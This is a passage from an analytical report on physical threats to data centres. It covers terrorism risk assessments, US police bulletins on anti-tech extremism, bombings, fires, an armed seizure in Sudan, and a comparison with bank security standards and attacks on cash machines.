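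### What Pool Re's probabilities mean

Pool Re published its assessment in 2026, using information up to 26 January. It states its judgements in the standard terms of British intelligence, each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

| Pool Re's judgement about the UK | Phrase | Probability | Assumes that an attack happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists could intend to attack data centres | Realistic possibility | 40–54% | No |
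| Terrorists could be capable of a sophisticated attack on one | Realistic possibility | 40–54% | No |
| Islamist terrorists currently intend to attack them | Unlikely | 25–39% | No |
| The attacker would have an extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist or single-issue ideology | Likely | 55–75% | Yes |
| One person or a small cell would attack by simple means | Highly likely | 76–90% | Yes |
| The attacker would put damage or disruption before harming people | Almost certain | Over 90% | Yes |

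Pool Re's "highly likely" (76–90%) is the probability that an attack would be simple if one took place. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and would be the same if attacks were extremely rare. If the chance of a terrorist attack on a British data centre in a given year were 1%, the chance of a simple attack would be between 0.76% and 0.9%.

The 40–54% in the first row is the probability that terrorists could have the intent. Multiplying it by the 76–90% gives roughly 30–49%, but this is not the chance of a simple attack, because many people who intend an attack never attempt one. Pool Re gives no figure for how likely they are to act and no period for its estimate of intent, so an insurer could not set a premium from these numbers alone.

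Pool Re thinks Islamist terrorists are unlikely to target data centres because they prefer to kill members of the public. It sees a growing threat from accelerationists, who want to bring about the collapse of society through violence and see attacks on infrastructure as a way to do it. It also sees a realistic possibility of a threat from staff, who might, for instance, let an attacker in. In 2026, Veilleux-Lepage knew of no case in which a disenchanted AI researcher or developer had planned or committed political violence.

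Pool Re sees a realistic possibility that non-violent activists could want to demonstrate at British data centres, but says the authorities would be highly unlikely to designate such protests as terrorism.

Other forecasters are less careful. The *Data Centre Threat Report* (2026), from the British security trade, ranks campaign groups and terrorists on a single scale. Its forecast for April 2026 gives Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity, a "CRITICAL" score of 21, one point above right-wing terrorism. It also labels the same score "SEVERE" for espionage by hostile states. The report describes the British protests of February 2026 as "largely peaceful", with marches and leaflets. A site manager who hired guards according to this ranking would give such protests priority over right-wing terrorism.

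### The American bulletins and the objection to them

WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* revealed in May 2026 that US agencies had begun to warn one another about anti-tech extremists. It draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where local, state and federal police share intelligence. In one report, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicts that AI could within five years lead to mass protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED found no category for anti-tech extremism in the public guides of the FBI or Homeland Security.

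Several of the reports concern data centres directly. A fusion centre in western Pennsylvania warned that states, criminals and extremists "may target US data centers". Accounts differ on what a bulletin from northern Virginia, which has a great many data centres, says. According to SOFX, it says that anti-government extremists have already carried out planning against data centres and other infrastructure, and such planning would belong in the record. According to Computing, it says only that they may carry out such planning.

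*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) gives the fullest account of a single bulletin. A Philadelphia fusion centre wrote in the December 2025 bulletin that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres, but admitted that it had no specific information about plans to attack any in its area. Its examples included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. It listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and assembly that the US constitution protects, as an indicator of risk.

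Civil-liberties lawyers object that this treats protest as a warning sign. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that such reports have historically treated protest, or even just strong opinions, as "precursors to violence". He added that reports of suspicious activity are often vague and let officers see what they want to see. Critics also point out that some bulletins flag behaviour that is common at lawful protests, such as photography, watching security arrangements or attending demonstrations. Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the concerns of AI's critics legitimate and popular. The FBI replied that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes.

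The police have a reasonable case for paying attention to people who look closely at data centres, because some attackers do look at a site first, and Britain's security advisers tell data-centre staff to watch for it. But many innocent people do the same. Suppose 20,000 people a year photograph data centres or demonstrate outside them, and two of them intend an attack. An officer who suspected all of them would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. A specific threat against a named site is much rarer, and so is a better reason to investigate.

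Treating protesters as suspects could also make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage argues that anger is most likely to turn violent when people believe they have no lawful way left to object, and cites research on the anti-nuclear movement which found that governments that opened a dialogue early avoided the worst escalation. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from GNET, a research network on extremism, quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Such support is far more common than violence itself, and the article describes many of the grievances as legitimate.

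The bulletins add very little evidence about how often attacks happen. The Philadelphia one relies on news reports and social media posts, so it mostly repeats what was already public. News outlets then report the bulletins, and databases record the news, so a careless analyst could count a single angry post three times. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the WIRED story as a "hazard" because violence could follow.

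### Why the trend is hard to see

Once the cases are sorted by what happened, few attacks remain.

| Date and place | Target | Kind of event | Actor and motive | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, Montreal | University computer centre | Destruction at the end of a protest | Student occupation over racism; cause of the fire disputed | 97 arrests, some prison sentences |
| 1970, Madison | Army mathematics institute | Attack, one death | Four opponents of the Vietnam War | 23, 7 and 7 years; one man never found |
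| Late 1970s, Italy | Several computer centres | Attacks | Armed left-wing groups opposed to the state and multinationals | Convictions in wider trials |
| 1980–1983, Toulouse area | Computer companies | Attacks | CLODO, against surveillance | No convictions |
| 2007, London | Telehouse | Reported plot | Alleged al-Qaeda affiliates | Unclear |
| 2021, Virginia | AWS data centre | Foiled plot | Seth Pendley, to disable much of the internet | 10 years |
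| 2025, Memphis | xAI data centre | Alleged threat | One man, motive unclear | Terrorism charge |
| 2025, Kathmandu | Data centre | Attack | Crowd during mass unrest | Unclear |
| 2026, Indianapolis | Councillor's home | Attack on a person | Unknown, against a data-centre project | No conviction by April 2026 |
| 2026, Poland | Starlink station | Attack on another kind of site | Alleged Russian proxies | Arrests |

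The table lists one completed attack on a working data centre since 2007. This is not a reliable guide to how often such attacks happen, because the table includes only cases that reached the press or the courts, mostly in English, and operators have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Bloomberg Government notes that American companies may have to disclose some security incidents under data-breach laws and federal rules. Those laws may not cover an attack that damages a generator but involves no data theft.

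The Uptime Institute, which had recorded no outage from sabotage in 27 years when it reported in 2021, has the longest series. Even a perfect record of that length leaves room for doubt. If such outages occurred at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 27 years would be

*e*<sup>−27*r*</sup>

This is 5% when *r* is about 0.11. So if sabotage caused an average of one outage every nine years among the sites Uptime hears about, there would still be a 5% chance of Uptime having recorded none.

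Analysts need to count foiled plots and attacks separately. If the FBI assigned more undercover officers to the internet forums where people discuss such attacks, it would probably uncover more plots, and a combined total would rise even as the country became safer. But leaving out the plots would omit people like Pendley, who plainly wanted to attack a data centre.

The growing number of data centres also complicates the comparison. Suppose a country had four attacks in a year at 4,000 sites, and ten years later had six at 8,000. Attacks would have risen by 50%, but the rate per site would have fallen by a quarter. An owner deciding about fences needs the rate per site, while the police need the total because they have to respond to every attack.

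Changing definitions can affect the count more than any of this. Veilleux-Lepage cites Humpal for both 194 incidents of infrastructure terrorism in the United States between 1970 and mid-2025 and 163 direct incidents against the power grid in 2022 alone. These figures make sense together only if they count different things.

### A register that could settle it

A useful register would need a fixed definition of a data centre and a requirement that every operator above a certain size report incidents. Without these, a year with no entries could mean that incidents went unrecorded. Each entry would be classed as a threat, trespass, vandalism, a foiled plot, an attempted attack or a completed attack, and lawful protest would be excluded. The entry would also record whether the target was a working data centre, a construction site, a supplier of power or communications, or a person.

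The entry would also need the date, the country, whether there was unrest or war, and the harm to people, equipment, service and data. Motive should have its own grade of certainty, because a court may later reject what the police suspected in the first week. The keeper of the register would update each case when a court decided it, and would also have to count the sites of each type every year so that rates could be calculated.

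Bloomberg Government reports that data-centre companies already exchange intelligence on cyber threats through an industry group, whose members talk regularly to the FBI's office in northern Virginia. An independent body could collect reports of physical incidents in confidence and publish only totals, so that attackers could not learn which sites had been easy to enter.

Even with a complete register, it would take years to tell whether attacks were becoming more frequent. Suppose one country has averaged one attack every two years. Two attacks in the next two years would be double that average, but even at an unchanged underlying rate, two or more would occur in 26% of two-year periods. Ten attacks in ten years would be much stronger evidence of an increase, because an unchanged rate would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. Attempted intrusions are more common, so counting them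 would reveal a change sooner, provided someone had first confirmed that they rise and fall with attacks.

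## How much harm can explosives, vehicles, fire and armed intruders do?

Attacks on data centres are too rare to show how much harm a successful one would do. Better evidence comes from a bombing outside a telephone building, two fires that started among power equipment or batteries, and a wartime seizure. In each case the harm depended heavily on whether the service could run elsewhere and how soon engineers could get back to their machines.

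### Explosives

Blast weakens steeply with distance, because doubling the distance spreads the same energy through about eight times as much air. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the United States and NPSA in Britain therefore put stand-off distance first in their advice on vehicle bombs. Where an owner has too little land for this, they advise designing the building so that its frame stays up if one part fails and its windows do not break into flying splinters.

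Stand-off is much cheaper for an isolated campus than for a building in a city. A square data centre with sides of 200 metres and, for illustration, 50 metres of clear ground all round needs a site of 90,000 square metres, a little over twice the area of the building. For the same clearance, a city building with sides of 50 metres would need nine times its own area, and the owner usually can't buy the street outside. Stand-off doesn't protect against missiles and drones, which fly over the fence.

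The best-documented bombing of a communications building took place in Nashville, Tennessee, on 25 December 2020, when a man blew up a camper van in the street outside an AT&T building. According to CISA's *Communications Dependencies Case Study* (2022), the van had broadcast a recorded warning for residents to leave, and police were clearing the area when the van exploded. CHDS's *2020 Nashville bombing* reports that three people went to hospital and only the bomber died.

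At first, the equipment inside kept running on batteries. Cloudflare's *Internet traffic disruption caused by the Christmas Day bombing in Nashville* (2021) shows that AT&T's local internet traffic held up for more than five hours, then dropped sharply just before noon. By then the batteries were running out, and blast damage and flooding had disabled the backup generators. AT&T might have brought in other power supplies in time, but officials kept its staff out for almost 12 hours because they were unsure the building was safe and investigators were collecting evidence there. A member of Tennessee's emergency communications board called this delay the primary issue in the outages, according to Urgent Communications' *Tennessee board reports Nashville bombing impact on 911, future plans*.

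*Nashville bombing spotlights vulnerable voice, data networks*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY, says that damage to one building disrupted telephone and data services over hundreds of miles. Nashville's airport temporarily grounded flights. The Tennessee board counted 66 emergency call centres with outages, while CISA cites an unnamed source's figure of about 170 across several states. Ordinary customers had service back within three days, but the last call centres did not return to normal until 1 January. Some centres heard nothing from AT&T about the outage for six days, because the damage had also cut the links that carried its alerts.

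Organisations with a second means of communication did better. The police radio network was unaffected, and local hospitals used another provider for their backup phones. AT&T sent mobile satellite units for FirstNet, the network it runs for emergency services. According to the FirstNet Authority, these restored service near the site the same day, and nearly all other affected users regained service within 48 hours of losing it.

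A bomb at a data centre may disrupt service less than the Nashville bombing did, because a cloud service with running copies elsewhere can switch to them within minutes, whereas a telephone building connects particular lines in a particular area. The loss of equipment may be greater, since much of AT&T's survived the blast. The lockout is the part most likely to recur, because any bombed data centre will also be a crime scene. A recovery plan that relies on engineers entering the building the same morning is therefore likely to fail. After the bombing, AT&T began talks with officials about letting repair crews into such scenes sooner.

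### Vehicles

An attacker can use a vehicle to carry a bomb or to ram a gate, a wall or a group of people. Barriers protect against all of these. They also enforce stand-off distance, because without them a lorry could drive across 50 metres of lawn to the building.

The international standard for such barriers, ISO 22343, has two parts. The first sets out the crash test used to rate a barrier, including the type of vehicle, its speed and angle, and how the laboratory measures how far the vehicle gets. The second gives buyers guidance on choosing, installing and using barriers. A certificate from this test records how one sample performed against one kind of impact. It does not cover explosions, and it applies only if the installer has built the barrier and its foundations as the manufacturer did for the test.

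The layout of the road matters as much as the barrier. The energy of a moving vehicle is

*E* = ½*mv*²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. If a bend in the approach halves the speed a driver can reach, the barrier has to absorb only a quarter of the energy. A site planner who thinks of this before the builders lay the road can often manage with a cheaper barrier. Gates have to open for deliveries, so the guards' routine matters too, especially on a campus where lorries pass through all day to build the next hall.

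No vehicle ramming of a data centre is documented well enough to estimate the harm. Pool Re names a vehicle as a simple means of terrorist attack on a British data centre, but none of the earlier incidents it lists was a ramming, and neither was any of the other attacks from Montreal in 1969 to Kathmandu in 2025. Rammings may still have happened, because a car driven into a gate might appear only in a local police log or an insurance claim. Judging from how the buildings are laid out, a vehicle without a bomb or a fire would probably cause local damage and endanger people nearby, but there are no recorded recovery times to test this against.

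### Fire

Pool Re also names fire as a likely weapon, and fire is the best-documented of the four threats because it often starts by accident. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Chemical engineers fight data center fires* (2026), the causes include battery failures, electrical faults, broken equipment and human error. These tend to overlap; for example, a mistake during installation may cause an electrical arc that sets a battery alight. The battery can then go into thermal runaway, a chemical reaction that produces heat faster than the battery can lose it. The reaction may spread to neighbouring batteries.

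*Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French state's industrial accident investigators, describes four kinds of protection that have to work together. Detectors warn people to leave and raise the alarm. Automatic suppression puts the fire out or holds it back until the fire brigade can act. Fire-resistant walls and floors confine it. A plan agreed in advance with the fire brigade covers how to cut the power and where to find water.

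Inert gas works well for suppressing fires outside the batteries, and it does not damage the electronics. But a lithium battery in thermal runaway also needs cooling, which takes a lot of water. Water and soot can ruin machines that the flames never reached.

#### Strasbourg, 2021

The BEA-RI report concerns a fire at the Strasbourg campus of OVHcloud, a French cloud company. At 00:35 on 10 March 2021, an alarm sounded in one of the data centres there. A guard found thick smoke two minutes later, and firefighters arrived at 00:59. Nobody was hurt, but the building burned down even though detection and response had worked about as well as they could have.

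None of the five buildings on the campus had automatic fire suppression. The one that burned had openings to let in cool air, and smoke reached detectors on every floor within 15 minutes. Firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water while the equipment was live. They asked almost at once for the power to be cut, but the site had backup generators and batteries as well as a grid supply, which delayed them. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe only from about 02:30, by which time the whole building was on fire.

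Walls made a clear difference to how badly the fire damaged the neighbouring buildings. One building had walls designed to resist fire for two hours and had limited damage, although somebody had left fire doors open during the evacuation. Another had less protection and lost four of its 12 rooms.

OVHcloud's recovery log, *Información actualizada sobre la situación en Estrasburgo* (2021), lists 14,046 servers lost in the destroyed building and about 120,000 services wholly or partly affected. At the worst point, some 3.6 million websites were unreachable. By 23 April, six weeks after the fire, 113,000 services (94%) had fully recovered. The rest returned at the beginning of May, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*.

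The company spent much of that time on servers that had not burned. More than 80 specialists cleaned soot from up to 700 servers a day, and staff then restarted them rack by rack. On 19 March, new smoke in a battery room forced the company to cut power to two buildings again, which delayed the work by three days.

OVHcloud had an advantage over most operators because it builds its own servers. It had 2,000 in stock and raised production from 1,500 a week to more than 3,000. Building 14,046 replacements would take less than five weeks at the higher rate, compared with more than nine at the original rate. The owner of an AI training campus would have to wait behind other customers for new chips.

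Some customers never got their data back. Backups were an optional extra for most of them. France Bati Courtage had bought automatic backups, but OVHcloud kept them in the same building as the original data, and the fire destroyed both. BTW Media reports that an appeal court found a breach of contract in 2025 but applied the contract's limits on liability and awarded only €1,800.48.

BEA-RI could not establish why the fire started. It recorded almost simultaneous faults in a power unit and in the batteries connected to it in another room. It listed moisture and recent maintenance among the possible causes, but some news reports presented moisture as the established cause. An insurer trying to tell accident from arson may face the same uncertainty, even with 300 cameras on the site.

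OVHcloud has since rebuilt. Techzine's *OVH opens fire-fortified datacenter at the site of its 2021 fire* describes a data centre that keeps its batteries outside the building in fire-rated containers and its power equipment in isolated rooms.

#### Daejeon, 2025

South Korea's government ran hundreds of its computer systems from one centre in Daejeon. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire there while workers were moving batteries out of a fifth-floor computer room to separate them from the computers in case of fire. The Korea Times (2025) reported that about 100 people got out safely, that one worker had minor burns, and that firefighters took nearly 22 hours to put the fire out.

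The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). By these early figures, 85% of the systems that stopped had not burned. Officials later raised the total to 709. Citizens lost access to the main government website, digital identity cards and the system for booking cremations. The outage also disrupted post offices and public procurement.

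Only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup server ready to take over, according to figures obtained by a member of parliament and published in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 destroyed systems had one.

*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan from South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives the fullest account of the recovery. Firefighters had put out the fire by 18:00 on 27 September, but staff had to restore the cooling and the network before they could start any systems the next evening. All 40 top-priority systems were running by 31 October, five weeks after the fire. Staff had restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November and the other 16 in another city by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

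Accounts of the lost data conflict. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, reported the loss of more than 850 terabytes that had no backup. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* says the losses included G-Drive, where civil servants kept their work files. Files stored only on G-Drive were permanently lost. Yet the centre's director said in October that there had been "no significant data loss", though he may have meant the databases behind public services.

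The government set aside 178 billion won from its reserves for the recovery. It then planned to spend 306 billion won in 2026 on backup arrangements for 134 systems. The committee's plan shows how much the price depends on the speed of recovery:

| Arrangement | Target for recovery | Systems planned for 2026 | Average cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites running at once | Up to one hour | 13 | 16.3 billion won |
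| Live copy of the data, with servers to be found after a failure | One to five days | 121 | 0.8 billion won |

The faster arrangement costs about 20 times as much per system, though the comparison is rough because the systems differ in size. On direct costs alone, the government would have done better to pay for an occasional recovery than for the backups, so the case for the backups depends on the three months of disruption to everyone else.

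The fire was also preventable. South Korea had tightened the rules for private data centres after a fire in 2022, but government sites fell behind. In June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities running the state's more important systems still had no separate battery room. New rules for public sites, in force since February 2026, require batteries to be spaced apart and surrounded by fire-resistant walls. The state auditor later found illegal electrical work by an unregistered contractor, a poor first response and weak backups (김, 2026, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*). The government now plans to close the centre in 2030 (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*).

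The committee also wants every public body with a backup site to rehearse switching to it at least once a year. It cites the state nuclear power company as a model, because the company cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning to test whether the backup takes over.

#### From accidents to arson

Both fires started deep inside a building, where an outsider could start one only by getting past the fences, guards and doors, although an insider would already have access. The losses in Strasbourg and Daejeon are therefore a good guide to the damage a fire can do once it has taken hold indoors, but they are little help in estimating how often an arsonist would get that far. Separation and suppression work whoever starts the fire, so the risk of accidents alone can justify paying for them.

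That risk may be growing. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* takes its headline finding from a database called the Energy Incident Register. The Uptime Institute found a five-year fall in outages per site, according to TechRepublic's *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*, but this does not contradict the doubling, because the number of sites has grown.

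A small fire may also cause no outage, and better reporting would raise the register's count. Anyone using the register to set fire-insurance premiums would need separate counts of fires and power failures, since most power failures destroy nothing.

### Armed seizure

An armed group that captures a data centre controls the building, the machines and perhaps hostages, but may not get the data. If the disks are encrypted and the keys are kept elsewhere, the group cannot read them, although encryption protects a disk that is switched off better than data in use on a running machine. If the group destroys the disks, a customer whose only copy of the data is in the building still loses it.

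Capturing a data centre also does not necessarily give the captors control of the service. An operator with spare capacity can move the work to another site and stop trusting any machine in the captured one. The captors can then damage or sell the equipment, but they have little to bargain with. They gain far more if the service cannot run anywhere else.

That happened in Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023. By early 2024, the RSF held most of the capital, Khartoum, including the main data centres of all three large telecommunications companies, according to Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*. On 2 February, MTN and Sudatel, which together have 74% of the internet market according to the Internet Society, lost service. The third company, Zain, also lost service.

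The captors seem to have wanted leverage. Industry sources told Reuters that RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur, a western region the RSF controlled (Hit 96.7, *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*). An RSF source denied involvement in the outages. None of these accounts describes the theft of customers' data, so the Khartoum case doesn't show how well encryption protects data from armed intruders.

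The loss of the telecoms networks also disrupted online payments, which millions of people relied on for food and other essentials, according to The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say*. Families could not reach one another during the war. In Khartoum, people who exchanged bank transfers for cash charged a commission of up to 30%.

Sudani set up a new data centre in Port Sudan, on the coast, and restored service in army-held areas in less than two weeks, though users complained about its quality. Customers elsewhere had to wait for the captors to let service resume. The head of Zain Sudan said that its engineers only needed to regain access to restore its service, but that every delay would make the restart harder. The Internet Society recorded 107 days of disruption in all.

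No fence or guard force could have prevented this, because the intruders were the strongest force in Khartoum. The usual model of detection, delay and response depends on someone stronger than the intruders arriving. In a country at peace, police or soldiers would surround a captured site, and the captors would probably hold it for hours or days. There is no well-documented case of such a siege at a data centre, so the length of the interruption is a guess.

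### Comparing the four

| Threat | Best-documented case | Harm to people | Main losses | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Nashville, 2020 | Three injured, bomber killed | Telephone and data service in several states; 66 to about 170 emergency call centres affected | Three days for most customers, a week for the last call centres |
| Vehicles | None for a data centre | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
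| Fire | Strasbourg, 2021 | None | 14,046 servers; some customers' data | 94% of services in six weeks |
| Fire | Daejeon, 2025 | One minor burn | 96 systems destroyed, 709 stopped; over 850 terabytes of data | Five weeks for top-priority systems, 95 days for all |
| Armed seizure | Khartoum, 2024 | Cannot be separated from the war | Three national networks | Less than two weeks in some areas; 107 days of disruption in all |

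Fire caused the greatest documented loss of equipment and data, and it is also the threat that owners know best how to limit. The seizure in Khartoum caused the longest interruption. It may have destroyed fewer machines than either fire, but the companies could not send anyone in to restart the equipment. Although the Nashville bombing was the most violent of these events, it had the shortest recovery because most of the equipment survived and AT&T had mobile units to send.

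This order could easily change with better evidence. There are no documented cases for vehicles and only one or two for each of the other threats. Those cases are well known partly because they went badly, whereas a fire that sprinklers put out quickly seldom leads to a national inquiry. Two of the five rows also concern telephone companies, whose customers depend on a local network in a way that cloud customers do not.

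Spare capacity affected recovery at least as much as the type of threat did. If all 709 systems in Daejeon had also been running in a second city, the same fire would have interrupted government services for perhaps an hour, although the building's owner would still have had to replace the computer room. An insurer should therefore price the two losses separately, using the walls and sprinklers to estimate damage to the building and the customer's last successful failover test to estimate the interruption.

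## Are data centres guarded better or worse than banks?

A bank branch must protect cash, customers and staff, mostly from thieves. Adam Hoogland, who leads the FBI's violent crime unit, says in Security Management's *FBI Data Illustrates Criminal Commonalities in Bank Robberies* that most bank robbers "want to be in and out". A data centre must protect expensive hardware, data and a continuous service. A thief may want the hardware or the data, but a saboteur who wants to stop the service doesn't need to take anything.

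Defences that work for a bank branch may not work for a data centre. A branch can let a robber leave with a little money and give the police footage of the robber's face, which is safer for everyone than a struggle at the counter. According to a summary of FBI data by Pinkerton, a security company, the authorities identified 52% of American bank robbers from 2019 to 2023. A data centre has to stop saboteurs before they finish, because identifying them afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

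### What the law requires of banks

American banks have had to meet minimum physical security standards by law for more than half a century. The *Bank Protection Act of 1968* gave each federal banking regulator six months to set these standards for security devices and procedures. They had to be "reasonable in cost", discourage robbery, burglary and larceny (theft without force), and help to identify and catch offenders.

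The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, publishes its version as *Minimum Security Procedures* (2018). The board of directors must appoint a security officer, who has up to 180 days to develop a written security programme for each branch and must report to the board at least once a year on how well it works. The programme covers opening and closing, the safekeeping of cash, staff training, the preservation of evidence, and the choice, testing and upkeep of security devices. Every bank needs at least:

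- a vault, safe or other secure space for cash
- lighting at night around any vault that is visible from outside
- an alarm that promptly alerts the nearest police
- tamper-resistant locks on outside doors and on windows that open

Guards are not on the list, and the rule mentions cameras only as one possible way to identify criminals. The security officer decides what else the branch needs after considering local crime, the cash at risk, the distance from the police, the cost, the other measures in place and the building. The rule doesn't require anyone to compare the police's response time with how long the vault would delay a break-in.

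The rule applies to offices that take deposits, pay cheques or lend money. As written, it does not cover a separate building that holds only the bank's computers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has a similar rule for federal savings associations, *Security Procedures*, which is also based on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. That act requires physical as well as technical safeguards for customers' information. A bank must therefore protect the records in its data centre, but the law does not specify which locks and alarms to install there.

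Germany's nearest counterpart is DGUV Vorschrift 25, a workplace-safety rule that requires banks to protect their staff from robbery. German lawmakers have recently focused on explosive attacks on cash machines. A law with harsher penalties and wider investigative powers took effect in early 2026, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Geldautomatensprengungen gehen deutlich zurück*. Fiedler (2025) reported in *Gesetz zu Geldautomatensprengungen im Bundestag* that, while parliament was debating the law, the German insurers' association urged politicians not to neglect prevention and technical standards.

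Banks have resisted stricter requirements over attacks on cash machines. In its lobbying entry, *Keine verschärften Anforderungen für Banken wegen Angriffen auf Geldautomaten* (2025), the association of Bavarian savings banks argues that attacks fall in the long term only when the police catch the offenders, and that banks' own measures can only support this. According to Lercher's *Bundesrat*, the Swiss government also sees no need to change the law.

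### How insurers use vault grades

The FDIC rule requires a secure space for cash but doesn't specify how strong it must be. Testing laboratories and insurers set standards for that. Under the European standard EN 1143-1, testers attack a sample safe or vault and grade it by how much effort it withstands. The American standard UL 608 grades vault doors by how long they resist attack, in classes from 15 minutes to two hours.

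Insurers then set a cash limit for each grade. In Britain they usually cover about £10,000 overnight in a grade 1 safe and about £100,000 in a grade 5. A business that wants to keep more cash has to buy a better safe or send the money away more often. Insurers have a reason to set the limits carefully, because they pay if a safe fails.

A vault's grade gives the owner a measure of how long it would delay an attacker, which can be compared with how long help would take to arrive. If the local police station closes and help would arrive too late, the bank knows that it needs a stronger vault or has to keep less cash in it.

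Data centre owners can also buy doors and walls tested for resistance to forced entry, for example under the British standard LPS 1175. But the common data-centre certificates do not show customers how long the barriers between the fence and the servers would delay an intruder in total. A data hall is also harder to close off than a vault. A bank can lock its vault all night, but servers need power, cooling and network links at all hours, and technicians must be able to reach them.

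### Why American bank robbery has declined

Crime and Justice News' *Bank Robberies See Dramatic Decline Over Past Few Decades* reports 1,362 bank robberies in 2023, the latest year with detailed FBI figures on bank crime, down from 9,540 in 1992. Over 20 years, bank robberies fell by 83%, while robberies of all kinds fell by 50%. In 2023, for the first year on record, nobody died in a bank robbery reported to the FBI, compared with 21 deaths in 2003.

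Published totals for bank robbery do not always cover the same crimes. The FBI's figure of 1,740 for 2022 includes burglaries and larcenies as well as robberies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts 1,415 of these as robberies of commercial banks. Pinkerton's figure of 18,000 bank robberies a year is wrong, because its monthly average of 150 comes to 1,800 a year. Bank robbery has probably declined further since 2023. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that robberies of all kinds fell by 18.5% in 2025, but it has no separate figure for banks.

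The 1968 law does not explain much of the decline. In about 1970, soon after it took effect, the FBI counted just over 2,000 bank robberies, according to The Conversation. The number rose almost fivefold by 1992 with the minimum standards in force, although it might have risen further without them. The crime analyst Jeff Asher, whose work Crime and Justice News summarises, thinks the growth of online shopping is the most obvious explanation for the later fall. Robbery also became less profitable, as the average haul fell from about $9,600 in 2003–2008 to about $7,500 in 2009–2013.

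Evidence about guards is weaker than it first appears. Security Magazine reported that only 51 of 1,023 bank crimes in one quarter around 2011 took place at banks with guards, and concluded that crime was far more likely at banks without them. The figures can't support that conclusion unless we also know what share of all branches had guards. If 5% did, guarded branches suffered crimes at about the same rate as the rest. If 20% did, a guarded branch was only about a fifth as likely to suffer a crime as an unguarded one.

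Banks have a financial reason to do without guards. The United States has roughly 75,000 bank branches, so 1,362 robberies in a year is about one for every 55 branches. At $7,500 per robbery, the average branch would lose about $140 a year, less than a guard would cost for a day or two. The safety of staff and customers is a better reason to hire guards. Fox News reports that some Colorado banks have done so, while others lock their doors and let customers in one at a time.

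Data centres are attacked less often than bank branches but have much more to lose in each attack. By the same break-even reasoning as for barriers, guards who cost, say, $400,000 a year would pay for themselves if they prevented one $400 million loss in 1,000 years. It could therefore make sense for an owner to employ more guards than a bank branch does, even if nobody had ever attacked the site.

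### Fewer explosions at German cash machines

As hold-ups became rare, criminals turned to cash machines. In the United States, the FBI counted 31 bank robberies aimed at the machines in 2019 and more than 200 in 2020, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). In Europe, an industry association counted 4,549 physical attacks of all kinds on cash machines in 2018, with losses of €36 million, according to FStech's *Physical ATM attacks in Europe on the increase*.

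Explosive attacks on cash machines in Germany peaked in 2022. *Angriffe auf Geldautomaten*, a report by the federal criminal police (BKA), counts 461 in 2023. The total fell to 269 in 2024, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Sprengung von Geldautomaten in den Jahren von 2005 bis 2025* (Bundestag, 2026). The attackers got cash in 144 of those attacks and took about €13.4 million, or about €93,000 per successful attack. The government had no final national figure for 2025 when it answered in May 2026.

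State figures suggest the decline has continued. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2026), a state parliament, published counts of 42, 43 and 15 attacks for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and none for the first half of 2026. In North Rhine-Westphalia the number was still falling in July 2026, according to ntv's *Rückgang der Geldautomaten-Attacken geht weiter* (2026).

The insurer R+V and Berlin's government explain the fall in attacks differently. R+V reported in July 2026 that attacks had fallen by almost 70% in two years. It attributed most of the fall to security measures it had worked on with cooperative banks, including dye that makes stolen notes unusable, fog systems and reinforced concrete housings. In Berlin, attacks fell from 44 in 2024 to six in 2025. In an answer to the state parliament, Berlin's government attributed much of that fall to several convictions after a complex investigation,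 together with other successful cases.

By mid-October 2026, cash machine attackers in the state of Hesse had obtained no cash that year, according to ntv's *Geldautomatensprenger gehen 2026 in Hessen bislang leer aus* (2026). Convictions may explain why fewer people attack, but they don't explain as well why the remaining attackers get no cash. Nationally, 46% of attacks failed in 2024. At that rate, even five attacks would all fail only about 2% of the time. Better protection is therefore probably part of the explanation in Hesse, while arrests seem to have mattered more in Berlin.

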